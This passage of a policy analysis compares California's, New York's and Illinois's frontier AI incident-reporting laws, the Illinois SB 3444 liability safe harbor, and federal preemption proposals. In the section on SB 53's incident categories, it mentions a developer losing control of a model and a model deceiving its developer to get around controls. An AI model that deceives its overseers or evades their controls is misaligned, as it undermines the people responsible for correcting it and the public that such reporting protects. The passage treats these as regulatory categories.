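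The same federal rule could also be accepted as a substitute in one state but not in another, because each state compares it with its own law. Suppose Congress required developers to report the same incidents as California does, but within ten days. That deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. A developer could follow the federal rule in place of California's but would still have to meet the 72-hour deadline in the other two states. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor had proposed copying California's 15 days, but legislators negotiated the shorter limit.

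Accepting compliance with other rules spares developers little work on incident reports. All three states require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, so a developer can write one report within 72 hours and send it to all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three laws are already similar enough to have effectively created a national standard. None of the three states accepts compliance with another state's law, and each keeps its own power to enforce.

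### The Illinois bill that resembled OpenAI's proposal

A rival Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, came much closer to what Lehane had requested. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model at release. A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would not be protected.

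A developer with a broadly similar safety protocol could instead satisfy these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU Code's safety requirements, or by making an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill also treated a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework.

Suppose a developer writes a suitable protocol, signs the EU Code, and then releases a model without running one of the tests in its own protocol. A terrorist uses the model to make a nerve agent and kills 150 people in Chicago. The developer would lose its protection under the bill's ordinary conditions because it did not follow its protocol, but would keep it under the alternative because it had agreed to be bound by the Code. The victims' families would then probably have to prove that skipping the test was reckless.

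The federal alternative had the same weakness. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models and let the government release information about models that were already public. But the developer did not have to act on any test results, so it could have kept its protection even if it released a model that had scored alarmingly well on a test of biological weapons skills.

No official would have decided in advance whether another state's framework was similar enough, so the question might have first come up in court, after a disaster. The clause could also have combined with California's. A developer that followed a designated federal rule would comply with California's reporting section and could then cite its compliance with California's law in Illinois, even though nobody in Illinois would have compared the federal rule with the Illinois one.

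Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low". She explained that the defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter in lawsuits over highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer had caused an AI disaster intentionally. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that the bill would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement.

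In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces her testimony from the newsletter Transformer. Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill partly because it offered a path towards harmonisation with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for approval. Her explanation is plausible, since Lehane had asked California for similar harmonisation nine months earlier. But harmonisation was hard to separate from the safe harbor in this bill, because protection from liability was the main benefit of deemed compliance.

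OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead. Senate leaders extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times, and on 22 May the bill went back to the Assignments Committee without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### A faster rule that covers fewer incidents

All three enacted laws use the phrase "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than." This standard is easy to apply when a federal rule is stricter or weaker than the state law in every respect, but harder when the rule is stricter in one respect and weaker in another.

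Suppose a federal agency requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, but only if somebody has already suffered harm. SB 53, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Incident | SB 53 | Hypothetical federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | 15 days | 72 hours |
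| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside a test designed to provoke this, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days | No report |

The federal rule is five times as fast for the first three rows and useless for the fourth. But California's SB 53 gives developers only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the federal rule allowed 72 hours in those cases too, it would be slower than SB 53 when speed matters most, so this comparison assumes that it copies the 24-hour limit.

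One way to compare the two rules is to count the days before officials learn of each incident. Suppose there are ten incidents in a year, six that caused harm and four of deception, and developers always report on the last permitted day. Officials would learn of the six harmful incidents 12 days earlier under the federal rule than under SB 53, a total gain of 72 days (6 × 12). If they learned of the four deceptions only after a year under the federal rule, they would learn of each one 350 days later than under SB 53, a total loss of 1,400 days (4 × 350). The gain and loss would be equal if officials learned of each unreported deception after 33 days, because the delay would then be 18 days for each, or 72 days in total (4 × 18).

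This calculation treats every day and every incident as equally important, which is hard to defend. Officials will often learn of deaths from the police or the news, even if the developer doesn't report them. Deception is the only one of the four that a developer must report before anybody has been hurt, and outsiders are unlikely to discover it. But an early report of stolen weights could help the authorities prevent a second attack, while a report of deception may give them nothing to act on immediately. Reasonable officials could disagree about which rule protects people better.

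SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no method for deciding. The office could require the federal rule to match California's on every point, in which case the rule fails. Or it could judge the rule as a whole and let the shorter deadline make up for the missing category. The stricter approach has a good textual argument behind it. "Critical safety incident" is a defined term that includes deception, so a rule that ignores deception does not really set standards for reporting critical safety incidents. But the word "substantially" must allow some differences, and the statute does not limit them to small ones.

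If the office did designate the federal rule, it would be unclear whether a developer that had declared it would follow that rule must still report to California when one of its models deceives it. The developer counts as complying with California's reporting section "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. It could argue that it has met that standard completely and need not report. California could reply that the federal standard covers only harmful incidents, so the state's own duty still applies to deception. California's reading would preserve more protection, but the developer would then have to follow two sets of rules, which the clause was supposed to prevent.

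Two rules that allow the same number of hours can also set different deadlines if their clocks start at different points. Suppose a developer sees suspicious activity on day 1, has good reason to believe by day 4 that an incident has occurred, and confirms it on day 20. In New York or Illinois, the 72 hours start with the reasonable belief, so the report is due on day 7. If a federal rule started its 72 hours at confirmation, the report would be due on day 23. In California, the 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident. If that means confirming it, as Route Fifty's account suggests, the report is due on day 35.

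A draft federal bill has already raised a version of this problem. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that its definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, but leaves out models that use deception to evade their developers' controls. The draft would therefore cover a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone, which SB 53 does not. California's legislators had also considered something broader, but according to a legislative committee analysis, they narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

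The draft would also apply only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while California requires incident reports from frontier developers of any size. A start-up with ample funding but little revenue could train a dangerous model without having to report incidents to the federal government.

### Has any state designated a federal rule?

The New York and Illinois clauses are not yet in force. California could have designated a federal rule since January 2026, but it probably has not, because there are few federal rules to designate. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Wilson Sonsini mentioned a designated rule when comparing the three states' clauses in July. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models.

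The closest existing law may be the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which provides for reports of serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. It is a poor match because it concerns attacks on organisations such as power companies and hospitals, not the dangers of frontier models. It also shows how long definitions can take. In June 2026, four years after Congress passed the law, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

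### Federal proposals to replace state law

If Congress does pass a frontier AI law, states may no longer get to decide whether the federal rule is equivalent to their own, because the US Constitution lets Congress preempt, or override, state law. A state that accepts a federal rule as equivalent keeps its own law and can later withdraw its acceptance. Preemption would remove both options, even if the federal rule protected people less well.

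The Trump administration has favoured federal preemption of state AI laws. CSIS reports that an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override burdensome ones. By July, the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law, according to Wilson Sonsini. The firm's lawyers thought Illinois's law might be more open to challenge because of its audits.

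The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The preemption would have lasted three years and overridden California's law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but considered it harmful overall because it would preempt so much state law.

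OpenAI's own position had changed by then. On 2 June 2026, it published a plan for Congress to write the main rules from the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The plan answers one objection to OpenAI's 2025 letter, because it would replace state rules with binding federal rules, not with a signature or a voluntary agreement. It would also spare developers from tracking new state bills, such as those in Michigan and Massachusetts, that might not follow the common pattern.

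The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the order in which the parts of OpenAI's plan take effect matters a great deal. Congress can preempt state law in a day, but the plan also depends on test methods, definitions and qualified auditors that do not yet exist. If these took three years to develop, there could be three years with neither state laws in force nor a working federal system. The states' own clauses avoid this gap because a state's rule stays in force until the state has judged a federal one good enough. Congress could do much the same by delaying preemption until the federal tests and audits were running.

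Later proposals would leave more power to the states. Obernolte and Trahan's draft developed into the FRONTIER Act, which the advocacy group Alliance for a Better Future called "a serious step forward" in a press release on Capitol Releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) counts it among three major proposals in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws.

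Somebody would then have to decide which state laws are stronger. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours but did not count deception as an incident, a developer could argue that California's 15-day rule was weaker and no longer applied. California could answer that its rule was stronger because it covered more incidents. A federal court might have to decide, and unless Congress wrote a method of comparison into the law, the judges would have no more guidance than California's Office of Emergency Services has now.
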